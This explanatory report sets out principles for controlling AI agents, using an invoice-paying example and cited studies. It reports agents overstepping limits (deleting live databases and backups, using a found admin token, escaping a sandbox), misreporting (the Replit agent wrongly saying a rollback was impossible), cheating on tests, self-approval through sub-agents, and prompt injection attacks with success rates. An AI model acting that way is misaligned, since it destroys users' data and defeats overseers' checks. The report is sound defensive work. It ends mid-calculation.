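# Core principles for controlling AI agents: separation of duties, layered validation, monitoring and human oversight

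## What an AI agent is and what a control principle does

An AI agent is a system in which an AI model chooses and carries out actions through software tools without being told every step. People use agents to write and run code, answer customers, pay bills, change records and send messages. A control is any arrangement that prevents, detects or corrects a harmful or mistaken action, and a control principle is a general idea about which controls to build. Four principles, most of them older than computing, recur in proposals from governments, standards bodies and companies: separation of duties, layered validation, monitoring and human oversight.

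### The parts of an agent

The US standards institute, NIST (2026), defines an AI agent system as at least one generative AI model plus "scaffolding software" that equips the model with tools. On its own, the model only turns text or images into text. Engineers have begun to call the scaffolding software a harness. According to United Nations University's *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* (2026), the model uses the harness to receive context, use tools, keep track of its work and produce effects in the outside world. Tools are functions such as searching a mailbox, running a database command or sending a payment. Memory holds notes and earlier results. Credentials are the passwords, keys and tokens that other systems use to identify the agent and decide what it may do.

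In an invented example with round numbers, a company's agent pays 10,000 supplier invoices a month. One in a hundred is faulty or fraudulent, such as a duplicate, a bill for goods that never arrived, or a forged notice that a supplier has changed its bank account. The agent's accuracy rate can be misleading here, because an agent that paid every invoice without checking would be right 99% of the time and still make 100 bad payments a month.

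For each invoice, the harness sends the model the goal, the text of the invoice and a list of available tools. The model returns a request, such as looking up the matching purchase order. The harness runs that request under the agent's credentials and adds the result to the model's context. The model then produces its next request, which might be to find the delivery record, send the payment or write the entry in the ledger. The cycle repeats until the model signals that the task is finished or the harness reaches its step limit, and no person has to read anything along the way.

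Problems can arise in any of these parts. The AI company Anthropic says of its own products that a well-trained model can still be exploited through a badly configured harness, an overly permissive tool or an exposed environment.

### Why the harm may come first

An agent's wrong request takes effect when the harness runs it, whereas a chatbot's wrong answer usually does no damage until somebody relies on it. In July 2025, a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted the live database of a customer, SaaStr, during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change anything. The agent then told its user that a rollback was impossible, but Replit's rollback restored the data. In February 2026, another coding agent, working for DataTalks.Club, deleted a live database and its automatic backups. The data was recovered a day later from a copy that Amazon's support staff held internally.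 *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu, 2026) recounts both cases and observes that the agents' instructions did not prevent either deletion.

An agent's speed makes this worse. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* relays an allegation from September 2026 that Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, wiped a developer's files. That works out to more than 460 files a second, which is too fast for any reviewer to keep up with. Six national cyber agencies warned in May 2026, in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, that agents can outpace human monitoring.

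The damage an agent does often cannot be undone. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) covers 207 incidents and exploits in which agents damaged or leaked files. Where the reports made clear whether the victim could recover, 23% ended in total loss and another 17% in partial loss. The agent's own account is also a poor way to learn what it did. Kaya and colleagues ran thousands of trials with small open-weight models. In at least one in five of the trials that caused damage, nobody could have learned from the agent what it had done, mostly because it ran out of steps before reporting. Larger models may do better, though the Replit agent, a commercial product, gave a wrong account.

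### Four sources of trouble

Many publicly recorded AI agent incidents result from honest mistakes by the agent. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) collects 199 incidents that depended on an action the agent chose. Of these, 72 caused harm in real use, and 62 of those involved no attacker. In those 62, the agent was carrying out its assigned task and missed an ordinary hazard.

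Wang and colleagues tested that explanation by rebuilding incidents offline. In their version of the Replit case, a model is asked to fix a bug. Running the software tests is a normal way to check a fix, but these tests share the live database, and running them wipes 1,206 records. Current models wiped the records in about half of the sessions. In 15 further sessions, the only change was that the tests used a temporary database, and every record survived.

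A badly specified goal causes trouble even when the agent pursues it competently. The six agencies give the example of an agent told to maximise a system's uptime, which switches off security updates because they force a restart. A real and much larger case came in July 2026, when OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents through a test of hacking skill. Wang and colleagues report that some of the agents had an impossible task and looked for a way to cheat. About 1,200 of them began sharing a message board that nobody had assigned to them, and 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a separate company, without any attacker directing them. In the invoice company, "clear the backlog by Friday" would be a badly specified goal because it rewards paying invoices but not checking them.

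An insider can misuse an agent that is permitted to do things the insider is not. In another of the agencies' scenarios, an organisation gives a software-update agent broad write access to its files. An employee outside the privileged IT group asks it to install a security patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because its permissions allow both, erasing evidence that a later investigation would need. Security researchers call such an agent a confused deputy, meaning a program that someone with less authority can get to use its authority on their behalf.

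An outsider can hijack an agent. NIST describes hijacking as an attack in which someone plants malicious instructions in data that the agent may take in, such as an email, a website or a code repository. This is usually called prompt injection. It works because the model receives its instructions and the data it reads as text in the same context, and can mistake one for the other. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public contest in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% to 8.5% of attempts.

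In most of the contest's scenarios, an attack also had to stay hidden from the user to win. In one attack, a fake marketing email contained instructions for an assistant to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. The contestants could see the conversation and knew which action to aim for, so the rates are an upper bound for this kind of single-turn attack. The models date from late 2025. Even low rates are only limited reassurance, because an attacker can try again. If the 0.5% rate held for invoices, a fraudster who sent 200 doctored ones could expect about one to work.

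Deciding how much weight to give accidents and attacks is harder than the 62-in-72 figure suggests. Prompt injections made up only 2 of those 72 harmful incidents, but 76 of the 89 attacks that researchers had demonstrated on real products. Attackers may so far have had easier routes, or successful injections may go unnoticed because attackers try to hide them. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) also counts events where the AI system was the target or where a person acted on its output, and it lists 92 attacks with real consequences and 87 failures without an adversary. Both collections contain only disclosed cases, and Kumar and colleagues say that theirs cannot be used to calculate failure rates. Headlines can also mislead. One blamed an AI agent for deleting a finished season of a Swedish television show, but the broadcaster's own investigation found human error.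 Designers have to plan for both accidents and attacks, because a filter that looks for injected instructions would find nothing in the Replit case.

### Preventing, detecting and correcting

Preventive controls stop an action before it takes effect. The invoice company might limit how much the agent can pay in a day. Detective controls reveal that something has gone wrong, for example by sending an alert when two payments have the same invoice number. Corrective controls limit or reverse the damage, for instance by recalling a transfer or restoring a database from a backup.

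Auditors generally prefer prevention. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits for Congress, publishes the internal control rulebook for US federal agencies, *Standards for Internal Control in the Federal Government*. The 2025 revision gives priority to preventive activities, and an appendix gives examples of both preventive and detective activities.

For agents, correction deserves more attention than that ordering implies. Kaya and colleagues ran a library of 22 typical mistakes by script, with no AI involved, against four database systems. The minimum backup arrangement in each vendor's documentation undid every loss of protected rows, but on two of the systems, an administrator account created by one of the mistakes survived the restoration. The backup also has to be somewhere the agent cannot reach. At the company PocketOS in April 2026, a coding agent found an overly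 powerful access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete the storage volume that held both the live database and its backups. The data was saved by separate copies that the hosting provider had.

Restoration only helps with things that a copy can replace. Data loss was the most common harm in Wang et al., accounting for 32 of the 72 incidents. Another 10 were disclosures of data, and a backup can't make exposed data, such as a password, secret again.

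### Where the principles come from

The oldest source of these control principles is bookkeeping. Hellenistic Egypt had one set of officials to collect taxes and another to supervise the collectors. Modern accountants call such arrangements internal control, which includes having different people authorise a transaction, hold the money and record what happened. An accounts department applies the same thinking when it compares the purchase order, the delivery record and the supplier's invoice before paying. Internal control aims to provide reasonable assurance at a cost proportionate to the risk.

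Computer security took up similar ideas once many people began to share one machine. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), the computer scientists Saltzer and Schroeder listed eight design principles. According to *Security Design Principles* (2012), the list grew out of five that Saltzer had drawn a year earlier from Multics, an early multi-user system. Two of the eight matter most here. "Least privilege" means that every program and user should have only the permissions the job requires, which limits the damage from an accident or error. "Separation of privilege" means that a lock with two keys, like the one on a bank's safe-deposit box, is safer than a lock with one. Different people or programs can hold the keys, so no single accident, deception or betrayal can open the lock.

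Classical access control checks whether a given party may perform a given action, one request at a time. Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, argues that the danger with agents lies in sequences of individually permitted steps. For example, an agent may be allowed to read a confidential contract and to send email, but doing one after the other can leak the contract. Tallam concludes that the old principles still hold but need new mechanisms, in particular checks that take account of what the agent did earlier in the session.

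### The four principles and their companion

Separation of duties requires that no party complete a sensitive task alone, for example by both proposing and approving it. The invoice agent may prepare a payment, but a different party must release it.

Layered validation passes an action through several different checks before it takes effect. It helps to the extent that one check catches what another misses.

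Monitoring means observing an agent's behaviour during and after its work to detect problems and respond to them. It requires a trustworthy record of what the agent did and a person or system that can act on an alarm.

Human oversight means that people approve an agent's actions beforehand, supervise them as they happen, or review them afterwards. They must be able to change the outcome, not just watch.

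All four principles depend on least privilege, which means giving an agent only the access its current task needs, and only for as long as the task needs it. An invoice agent with an administrator's credentials could approve its own payments, switch off a check, edit the log, or keep working after a manager told it to stop.

Least privilege has limits, because the permissions a job requires are often enough to do harm. Kaya and colleagues tested least-privilege settings, mostly taken from the vendors' documentation, on eight database systems. The settings reduced losses on six systems, but the reduction was clear on only two. They prevented agents from deleting whole tables, but on most systems agents could still delete individual rows, which ordinary work requires. On four systems the loss of original data hardly changed, and between a third and a little over half of that loss came from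 deletions requested by an injected instruction. In 24 of 4,032 trials, an agent bypassed the restrictions by reading and using an administrator's password that the experimenters had left in a table.

### Principle, rule and control

A principle gives a direction and a reason but leaves open how to follow it. A rule, such as "whoever prepares a payment may not release it", is narrow enough that someone can test whether a company obeys it. A specific control is the mechanism that enforces the rule, such as banking software that rejects any payment unless a second person has signed it with a separate key.

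Saltzer and Schroeder saw their principles as warnings, not absolute rules. A design that violates one may have a problem, so someone should examine it closely and decide whether the violation matters. For example, letting an agent pay for a small monthly software subscription without a second signature departs from separation of duties, but a sensible reviewer would accept it.

Confusing a rule with a control is more dangerous. At Replit, the user had told the agent many times to change nothing without permission. The rule was sound, but nothing enforced it, because the agent also held credentials for the live database. Wang and colleagues saw the same weakness when they re-created the message board from the Hugging Face incident. They gave half of the agents a task they could not complete without a missing key, and in one version they added a written rule against messaging other workers.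 Of the 50 agents without a key in that version, 39 posted on the board anyway.

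## Separation of duties: dividing who proposes, approves, acts and records

Accountants traditionally divide a transaction into four duties so that no one person can carry it out alone. The duties are authorising the transaction, holding the money or goods, recording what happened, and reconciling the records with the actual money or goods. Many offices use a simpler version in which one person, the maker, prepares an action and another, the checker, approves it, as with a cheque that needs two signatures.

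*Separation of Duty in Role-Based Environments* (Simon and Zurko, 1997) explains the rule with purchase orders. An employee who creates and approves orders can easily invent one and pocket the money. If the company requires a different person for each step, the two would have to conspire, and the fraud is more likely to be discovered. The second person may also notice an honest mistake.

The deterrence part of this reasoning does not apply to AI agents. Exposure deters people because they can lose their jobs or go to prison, but agents face neither penalty. Separation of duties therefore has to work by ensuring that no agent has the means to complete a harmful action alone.

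### Clark and Wilson's rule and NIST's control AC-5

Computer security took much of its version of separation of duties from a 1987 paper by David Clark and David Wilson, which compared commercial and military security. As Nash and Poland summarised the argument in *Some Conundrums Concerning Separation of Duty* (1990), a computer usually cannot check directly that its records match the world. For example, it cannot check whether the 40 chairs on an invoice arrived. Clark and Wilson proposed splitting each operation into parts and requiring a different person for each part, so that a false record would need several people to be wrong or dishonest about the same thing.

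Clark and Wilson also turned the idea into a rule that software could enforce. The system keeps a list of permitted combinations of a user, a procedure and the data that the procedure may touch on that user's behalf, and it refuses everything else. Someone who certifies a procedure as sound may not run it. They also suggested assigning steps to people at random, so that would-be conspirators could not count on working together. Simon and Zurko point out that the weak spot was the security administrator, who had to keep the duties apart by hand when granting permissions.

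NIST's *SP 800-53*, the US government's catalogue of security controls, covers separation of duties in control AC-5. It requires organisations to identify and document the duties that need separating, and to set people's access permissions to match. NIST says this reduces the risk of malicious activity "without collusion", meaning by one person acting alone. It adds that the staff who administer access should not also administer the audit, because they could then grant themselves a permission and hide having used it. Organisations also have to look across all their systems, because an employee's rights in the purchasing and payment systems may each be harmless but together may be enough to commit fraud. NIST includes AC-5 in its standard sets of controls for moderate- and high-impact systems.

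### Static and dynamic separation

Static separation bars anyone from holding both roles, so a person who may create orders may never approve one, even one that someone else created. Dynamic separation lets a person hold both roles but not use both on the same item.

Nash and Poland illustrate the difference with a purchasing department that handles invoices in three steps: recording the invoice, verifying that the goods arrived at the agreed price, and authorising the payment. With static separation, only clerks record, only purchasing officers verify and only supervisors authorise. Real offices are more flexible. A purchasing officer who has nothing else to do may help enter a backlog of invoices, and a supervisor may verify a complicated one. But according to Nash and Poland, an officer never verifies an invoice he entered himself.

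They proposed enforcing this by giving every invoice an electronic label with a slot for each kind of step. Each slot starts as either "not permitted" or "not yet executed". When someone completes a step, the software writes that person's user ID into the slot. Before allowing another step, it checks that the person may perform that kind of step, that the invoice permits it, and that the person's ID does not appear in any other slot. If somebody changes the invoice in a way that undermines an earlier step, the software can clear that step's slot, and the step has to be done again.

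Nash and Poland also warned against making the rule too strict. If only one authorised person is in the office at lunchtime and the software blocks all progress, people will get round it, for example by borrowing each other's passwords. Nash and Poland suggested letting a second authorised person redo the earlier step and take over responsibility for it, which frees the first person to do the later one. Simon and Zurko proposed a looser rule, under which one person may perform several steps on an item but not every step.

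Static separation is more practical for AI agents than for people. The main argument against it is that staff have to cover for one another, but a company can start another agent with different permissions in seconds. Static separation is also easier to verify than dynamic separation, because an inspector only has to read a list of permissions instead of the history of every invoice. Dynamic separation is still useful for the people who work with the agents. For example, a manager may be allowed to approve payments but should not approve one that she told an agent to prepare.

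### Dividing the invoice agent's work

An invoice agent that reads bills, matches them with orders, sends payments and writes the ledger performs all the duties by itself. The company could divide the work as follows:

- An agent proposes. It reads the invoice and drafts a payment with a supplier, an account number, an amount and an invoice number. It has no credentials for the bank.
- A policy gate approves. This is ordinary software outside the model that allows, refuses or escalates a proposed action by fixed rules. It looks up the supplier's account in the company's own register, compares the amount with the order, and searches for an earlier payment with the same invoice number. It passes large payments and changed bank accounts to a person.
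- A payment service acts. It holds the only bank credentials and sends nothing without a valid approval.
- A logging service records each step in a file that the other three cannot edit.

Suppose a fraudster sends a forged notice that a supplier has changed its bank account. The notice may well fool the agent, but the gate doesn't read it and only compares the account on the draft with the one in the register. Because the two differ, a person then has to find out why, preferably by phoning the supplier on a number the company already had.

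The joint guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its five partner agencies divides the work differently, telling developers to define roles such as "Orchestrator", "Reader" and "Actuator", with clear boundaries between them and delegations that expire. The agencies do not describe the three roles further, but the names suggest that one agent plans and hands out work, another gathers information, and a third makes changes. At the invoice company, the Reader would open suppliers' emails but could not pay anyone. A prompt injection hidden in an email would then reach an agent that cannot carry it out, although the Reader might still repeat the instruction in its summary for the Orchestrator.

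None of the three is a checker. The agencies deal with approval separately. They recommend requiring approval from several agents for actions with moderate stakes, and from a person as well when the stakes are high. The agents' agreement is worth less if they tend to make the same mistakes.

In one of the agencies' scenarios, an organisation without such a division lets an agent manage purchasing and, to avoid friction, gives it broad access to financial systems, email and contracts. Other agents come to rely on its output. An attacker then compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow and inherits all of the agent's privileges, which are enough to alter contracts and approve payments. The audit logs look legitimate because a trusted agent carried out every action.

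### What makes a division real

Two agents with different job titles do not have separate duties if one can reach the same result without the other. *AuthorityLens* (Chen, Jing and colleagues, 2026) measures this by finding the smallest group of participants that can bring about a given outcome. It covers 599 outcomes that require some authority, such as deleting a file outside the project or reading a file of credentials, in three coding agents: OpenAI's Codex, Google's Gemini CLI and OpenCode.

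In the two Codex modes that use approvals, 597 of the outcomes were possible. The agent could bring about 318 of them alone, and the other 279 also needed a reviewer, who is a person in one mode and an AI model in the other. An outcome therefore required an average of about 1.47 participants, or (318 × 1 + 279 × 2) / 597. The Full Access mode made only two more outcomes possible, for a total of 599, but it removed the separation entirely because the agent could bring about all of them alone.

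OpenCode has a planning mode that restricts the agent's ordinary file editing. Chen and colleagues found that a single participant could bring about the same 537 outcomes in this mode as in the building mode. The planning agent could still run commands and hand work to other agents that could also run them. In Gemini CLI's default mode, by contrast, adding an AI reviewer raised the average number of required participants from 1.86 to 2.84 without reducing what the system could do. These figures show how many participants are required, but they don't measure how well a reviewer reviews.

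**Separate identities and credentials.** A payment service cannot enforce a rule about who approves a payment if the maker and the checker use the same key. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend that each agent have its own cryptographic identity, and warn that attackers can steal keys shared by several agents. But separate accounts are not enough. Simon and Zurko argue that duties must be separated between users, not just between accounts, since one person can have several accounts. Similarly, two agents that take instructions from a third are like two accounts belonging to one user, even if the agents have different keys.

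**Neither party should be able to change the other's rules or records.** A checker offers little protection if the maker can rewrite the checker's rules. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026) describes a reference design in which one person drafts the rules, two others have to sign them, and the agents cannot write to the place that stores them. Someone who wanted to loosen a rule through a hijacked agent would also have to compromise two people's identities. Records need the same protection, and the six agencies recommend that agents have no write access to logs and that a person review any request to delete them.

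Even if the maker can't change the rules, it may control what the checker sees. The AAM/5C design acknowledges that an agent that falsifies the context it sends will get a false verdict, however sound the rules are. The checker therefore has to collect the decisive facts itself or get them from a source other than the maker. This is why the invoice company's gate looks up the bank account in the register instead of taking it from the draft.

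The maker can also influence a decision more subtly, by leaving options out. De la Chica Rodriguez and Vera Díaz (2026), researchers at the bank Santander, argue in *Towards Selection as Power* that whoever draws up the options has power over the decision even when somebody else makes it. An invoice agent that chooses which bills to put before a manager could leave out a disputed one, and every bill the manager saw would still pass every rule. In simulated financial scenarios, the researchers took the job of drawing up options away from the agent. The agent could then no longer fix the outcome with certainty, but the choices still tended to concentrate on some options.

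**An approval should cover one exact action and work only once.** If a manager approves "the payment to Acme" and the agent can still change the amount or the account, the payment that goes out may not be the one the manager approved. Systems usually guard against this by tying the approval to a digest, a short fingerprint that software computes from the content. Changing even one digit of the account number produces a different fingerprint, so the approval no longer matches. The approval must also become invalid after use, or the agent can send the same payment twice.

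Banks had a version of this separation of duties by 1990. Nash and Poland describe a sealed hand-held device, the RGL250, of which several thousand were in use. A clerk typed in a payment instruction, and two officers from different teams read it on the device's small screen and approved it. The device then computed an eight-digit code from the instruction. The bank that received the instruction computed the code again, so an altered instruction would no longer match. *L3M* (2026), which presents a software harness for agents, applies the idea to code. One agent builds a program but cannot run it, and a second agent receives the program by its digest and runs it but cannot change it. This split is optional in L3M.

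**No route by which agents approve for each other.** This condition is the hardest to meet, because agents can create other agents.

### How delegation turns separation into self-approval

Self-approval occurs when the party that made a request also approves it, directly or indirectly. According to an analysis by the company Kovrr, quoted in independent researcher Qishuai Jing's *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026), separation of duties works because a person cannot approve their own request, but agents can do so "by routing through each other".

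Suppose the invoice company forbids its orchestrating agent to release payments without a second agent's approval. The orchestrator, which has a backlog to clear by Friday, starts one sub-agent to prepare the payments and another to review them. It instructs the reviewer to approve everything on an attached list, and the reviewer complies. The log shows two agents with separate identities and an approval for every payment, but the orchestrator wrote both the proposal and the reviewer's instructions. This can happen even if the orchestrator is not malicious or hijacked, since creating a compliant reviewer may be the quickest way to finish the task.

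Chen and colleagues distinguish between replicating authority and separating it. They scored each participant from 0 to 1, giving a full point for an outcome it could bring about alone and half a point for one that needed one other participant. In the Codex modes with approvals, the main agent scored (318 + 279/2) / 599, or 0.764, as did every sub-agent it started. The sub-agents held the same authority as the main agent, and adding them did not increase the number of participants required for an outcome. A company that judges separation by its number of agents may therefore overestimate it.

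Delegation can also hide where a request came from. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes how this happens. An orchestrator summarises the user's task, and a sub-agent receives only part of the summary, then calls a tool with a credential that identifies the software but not the user. A checker at the end of the chain cannot tell who made the request, or therefore whether the same party is now trying to approve it. The proposals the paper reviews would preserve the whole chain of delegation, narrow the authority at each step, tie it to one task and leave evidence for an audit. The paper treats this as an intuition shared by a few early sources, not yet a consensus. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners similarly recommend that agents should not change their own privileges or start unapproved delegations without an expiry time and a record of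 who granted what to whom.

*AGENTCAP* (2026) describes one way to enforce such a chain. An agent holds a token, a signed digital permit that lists what the agent may do. It can pass on part of that authority by signing a narrower token. When a sub-agent presents its token, the software traces it back to the original. At each step it checks that the signature is valid, that the authority has only become narrower, and that nobody has revoked the token. It does not rely on the results of earlier checks. A separate rule specifies which types of agent may delegate to which, and how long the chain may grow.

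Narrowing stops a sub-agent from gaining authority that its parent never had, but it does not by itself stop self-approval. Suppose the invoice company gives its orchestrator permission both to prepare and to approve payments, so that it can pass one permission to each of two sub-agents. Both permissions are properly narrowed and every signature is valid, but the orchestrator still controls both sides. To prevent this, the company must ensure that the checker's permission and instructions never pass through the maker. AGENTCAP's rule about which types of agent may delegate to which could help, for instance by barring orchestrators from delegating to approvers. L3M has a built-in rule letting an agent issue grants to its children but never to itself, which blocks the direct form of the problem.

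A company can arrange all this when it runs every agent involved. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework written for the Australian government, points out that an organisation loses this control once its agents share an environment with other organisations' agents. For example, if two suppliers' agents confirm each other's delivery records, the invoice company may have no way to find out whether the same party instructed both.

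### An experiment with four roles

Jing tested separation of duties by building a system with four roles and attacking it. A planner drafts actions. A policy gate allows each action, refuses it or refers it to a person. An executor runs only what the gate has cleared, after checking the approval again. An auditor reviews the log on a schedule. The planner can submit either an ordinary text command or a structured request with a named operation and file locations, which the gate can check without interpreting command language. The gate applies 17 rules and contains no AI model. Jing assumed that the agent was the adversary, because it had either gone wrong or been hijacked, and that it could not alter the gate, the rules or the log.

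The benchmark has 313 cases. There are 54 ordinary tasks, 74 openly dangerous operations, 122 attempts to get a disguised dangerous action past the controls, 31 attempts to alter an action after approval or misuse the approval, and 32 deliberate breakdowns, such as a missing rule file. Jing fixed the cases before testing any version of the system. Five of the 122 disguised actions could not have run on any version, so the main results cover the other 117. Jing compared eight variants of the system, and these five show the overall progression:

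| Variant | Attacks that succeeded (of 117) | Harmless tasks refused (of 54) |
|---|---|---|
| No control | 115 (98.3%) | 0 |
| Simple gate | 51 (43.6%) | 0 |
| Full role structure | 36 (30.8%) | 0 |
| Full role structure, with a check of the exact content | 36 (30.8%) | 0 |
| The same, with a sandbox | 9 (7.7%) | 6 (11.1%) |

Checking the exact content made no difference to these attacks because it is meant to stop an agent from getting approval for one action and then running another. Jing's first version allowed this because it tied the approval only to the description of the action. Jing confirmed the flaw with a decoy file, which two of seven altered actions deleted. After the fix, none of the seven ran, and the share of the 31 tampering and misuse cases that the system blocked rose from 61.3% to 90.3%. A later version blocked only 77.8% of attempts to reuse an old approval. Making each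 approval single-use raised that to 100%.

Nobody had noticed either flaw by reading the design. The reusable approval had looked like one more case that passed. The other flaw made the system refuse some requests it should have considered, so it looked stricter when part of it was broken. Jing found both by running the system, which suggests that a company should try to break its own separation of duties as well as inspect the diagram.

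Jing also tested the simplest alternative, telling the model to seek approval before doing anything dangerous. Three models, Claude Opus 5, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GPT-6 Astra, each judged 150 of the cases five times. They permitted 78.1% of the dangerous operations. Their answers were also inconsistent, with all five agreeing in only 48.7% to 71.3% of cases, depending on the model. One model treated a bare request to go ahead as sufficient authorisation.

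Jing's headline figures, including the 78.1%, count a request for human approval as if somebody had granted it, so a model that followed the instruction and asked for approval counts as having permitted the operation. One of the three models asked for approval in 32.7% of its answers across all the cases and never refused outright, so it scored 100% on dangerous operations permitted. The experiment therefore does not show that the models ignored the instruction 78.1% of the time, although, as in the Replit case, the instruction stopped nothing by itself.

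### How much the division of roles contributed

The same counting rule applies to the four-role system. The system is designed to refuse any request that nobody answers, but the scoring assumes that every request is approved, as if the agent could approve its own. An attentive human checker would have stopped some of the attacks that Jing counted as successful, so the attack rates are higher than they would be in a well-staffed system. Jing did not measure how often a persuasive agent could talk a person into approving a request.

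The simple gate brought the largest improvement, stopping 64 of the 115 attacks that succeeded without any control. Since the gate is a separate party that the agent cannot alter, this supports the basic idea of maker and checker. Replacing the simple gate with the full role structure stopped another 15, but it also changed several things at once, including how the system handled faults and which kinds of request it accepted, so Jing does not credit the gain to any single change. The auditor is very unlikely to have contributed, because it reviews actions after they have happened.

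The last large gain came from the sandbox, a closed computing environment that limits what an agent can reach. It stopped 27 of the remaining 36 attacks, and nothing else changed between those two variants. Jing warns against crediting the whole result to the role structure.

The figure of 7.7% comes from a model of how the sandbox should behave, so Jing also ran a subset of the attacks against the real one. Of the 66 that gave a usable result, 5 (7.6%) had an effect. Although the rates are almost the same, none of the five attacks that the model predicted would succeed did so; a different five succeeded. In one of these, the agent escaped the sandbox and deleted a file outside its permitted area. When Jing compared runs with the real sandbox on and off, the sandbox stopped 45 of 88 attacks that ran without it, and no attack that failed without it succeeded with it.

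Chen and colleagues help explain why the sandbox mattered so much. In their account, a control changes who has authority either by requiring another participant before an outcome can happen or by removing ways to reach it. The gate adds a participant, but it can only stop a dangerous action it recognises, and an agent can word the same action in many ways. The sandbox makes some outcomes impossible however the agent words its request. At the invoice company, taking the bank credentials away from the preparing agent would have the same effect, because no draft, however worded, could then move money without the payment service.

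The sandbox also caused all six refusals among the 54 harmless tasks. The gate's rules allowed work in a temporary folder that the sandbox did not let the agent write to, so the gate approved some tasks that then failed. A designer could probably avoid some of these refusals by giving the gate and the sandbox the same boundaries.

Other results are less encouraging. By a separate measure, the system with every control in place still wrongly allowed 23.0% of dangerous operations, compared with 31.1% for the simple gate alone. When Jing deliberately broke parts of the system, it refused to proceed in 87.5% of cases. In the rest, the fault did not stop the action. The log also lost entries when several programs wrote to it at once, until Jing fixed the problem.

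The study's only author designed the system, wrote the attacks and ran nearly everything on one Windows computer. Another team with other attacks might find a very different success rate. The order of the results is more likely to hold than the exact percentages, because a fixed check outside the model and a limit on what the agent can reach do not depend on which model the agent uses.

Jing left collusion between agents out of scope, and so did de la Chica Rodriguez and Vera Díaz. The test set one adversarial agent against a gate it could not instruct or replace. It therefore does not measure how well separation of duties would hold up against an orchestrator that creates its own reviewer.

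## Layered validation: several checks before an action takes effect

Any single checker will miss some faults, even one fully separate from the maker. Layered validation therefore adds checks of different kinds, which security engineers call defence in depth. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies recommend overlapping controls wherever information enters or leaves an agent system. *Design principles*, from Amazon's cloud business AWS, adds the agent's memory and messages between agents to the list of things to check, and warns that the agent itself is not a security boundary.

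### One invoice through six layers

Suppose a furniture supplier emails the invoice company a bill for 40 chairs at $150 each, or $6,000 in total.

An input check receives the email and its attachment, then passes them on, adds a warning or sets them aside. It typically looks for text that reads like an instruction to the agent, such as a line in white letters telling it to pay another account. It misses false information that contains no instruction. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a separate kind of attack and gives attacker-supplied values for financial settings as an example. A forged bill with a fraudster's account number would pass, as would an honest bill with a mistake in it.

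The agent then drafts a payment, and a form check examines the supplier, account number, amount, currency and invoice number. The check accepts the draft or returns it with an error message. Software can require the amount to be positive and the account number to have the right length. These rules would stop a payment with a missing digit in the account number, but not a payment of $9,000 for a $6,000 bill, because both are valid amounts.

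The policy gate then compares the draft with the company's own records, including the warehouse's delivery record, and allows, refuses or escalates the payment. Its verdict depends on the accuracy of those records. If a warehouse clerk signed for 40 chairs when only 30 arrived, a draft payment for 40 matches the delivery record and the gate allows it. The gate also misses any fault that no rule covers.

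The gate has to check permissions again for every payment. In one of the Australian Signals Directorate's scenarios, a customer-support agent keeps using authorisations from startup. An attacker who has compromised one of the agent's components uses those authorisations to reach account-management functions, then moves on to the agents that handle billing and refunds.

A second AI model reads the invoice, the order and the draft, and returns a verdict with a reason. It can catch problems that no rule covers, such as a supplier that has only ever sold cleaning products, or chairs meant for an office that closed in March. It may also miss them, or accept a false but plausible explanation. The clerk's delivery record will probably also mislead the model, which has no other way to count the chairs.

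A spending limit adds each approved payment to the day's running total and blocks the payment if the new total would exceed the limit. Like a sandbox, it limits the damage without checking whether the request is legitimate. A $50,000 daily limit would prevent a hijacked agent from stealing more than that in one day, but it would still allow eight fraudulent payments of $6,000.

Finally, a result check compares the bank statement with the approved draft and the ledger, and reports whether they match. It can reveal that the payment went out twice, or that it failed but the agent recorded it as paid. It can't detect fraud if the company paid a fraudster exactly as approved, because the records all match. The check runs after the money has left, so the most it can do is prompt someone to recall the payment.

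Yin (2026), in *The Same Zero*, distinguishes evidence of intent (someone authorised the action), truth (a fact is as stated) and effect (the action had a certain result). Yin blames most authorisation failures on confusing intent with effect. A manager's recorded approval of the chair invoice shows that she wanted to pay it, but not that 40 chairs arrived.

### Fixed rules and model judgement

The form check, the gate, the spending limit and the result check can all use fixed rules. These rules return the same verdict every time for the same draft and records, and anyone can read them to find out why. A model can judge a wider range of problems, but its verdicts are less consistent. In Jing's experiment, models often gave conflicting verdicts when they judged the same case five times.

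*CAITLYN* (2026) tested both approaches on four collections of prompt injection attacks. A layer of fixed keywords and patterns raised no false alarms but caught only 3.2% to 48.4% of the attacks, depending on the collection. A layer of AI checks caught 73.1% to 96.8% but flagged 6.0% of harmless inputs. The AI checks took about 8.5 seconds per inspection, compared with a hundredth of a second for the patterns.

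Keyword rules do badly because an attacker can reword the instruction. Rules that compare facts, such as the gate's check of the account number, don't have this weakness. In 50 invented scenarios, Yin found that a keyword filter let through 20% of attacks. A gate that required a confirmation recorded by the platform let through none, although the model proposed the risky action in about half of the cases.

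*MAS-Guard* (Kachuee, Htut and colleagues, 2026) divides the checks between code and AI models. Code checks whatever it can, such as the format of a message or which agents may contact each other, while AI models judge questions of meaning, such as whether a message gives away private information.

### How many faulty invoices slip through

The invoice company receives 100 faulty invoices a month among its 10,000. Suppose it has three checks, each of which misses 20% of the faulty ones. If the misses are independent, knowing that one check missed a fault says nothing about whether the others will. The share that slips through all three is then the product of the miss rates:

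0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008, or 0.8 of the 100 faulty invoices.

Now suppose that 10 of the 100 fall into a shared blind spot, like the clerk's false delivery record, where all three checks fail for the same reason. Each check still misses 20 invoices overall, so it misses the 10 in the blind spot and 10 of the other 90, or one in nine. The number that slips through is:

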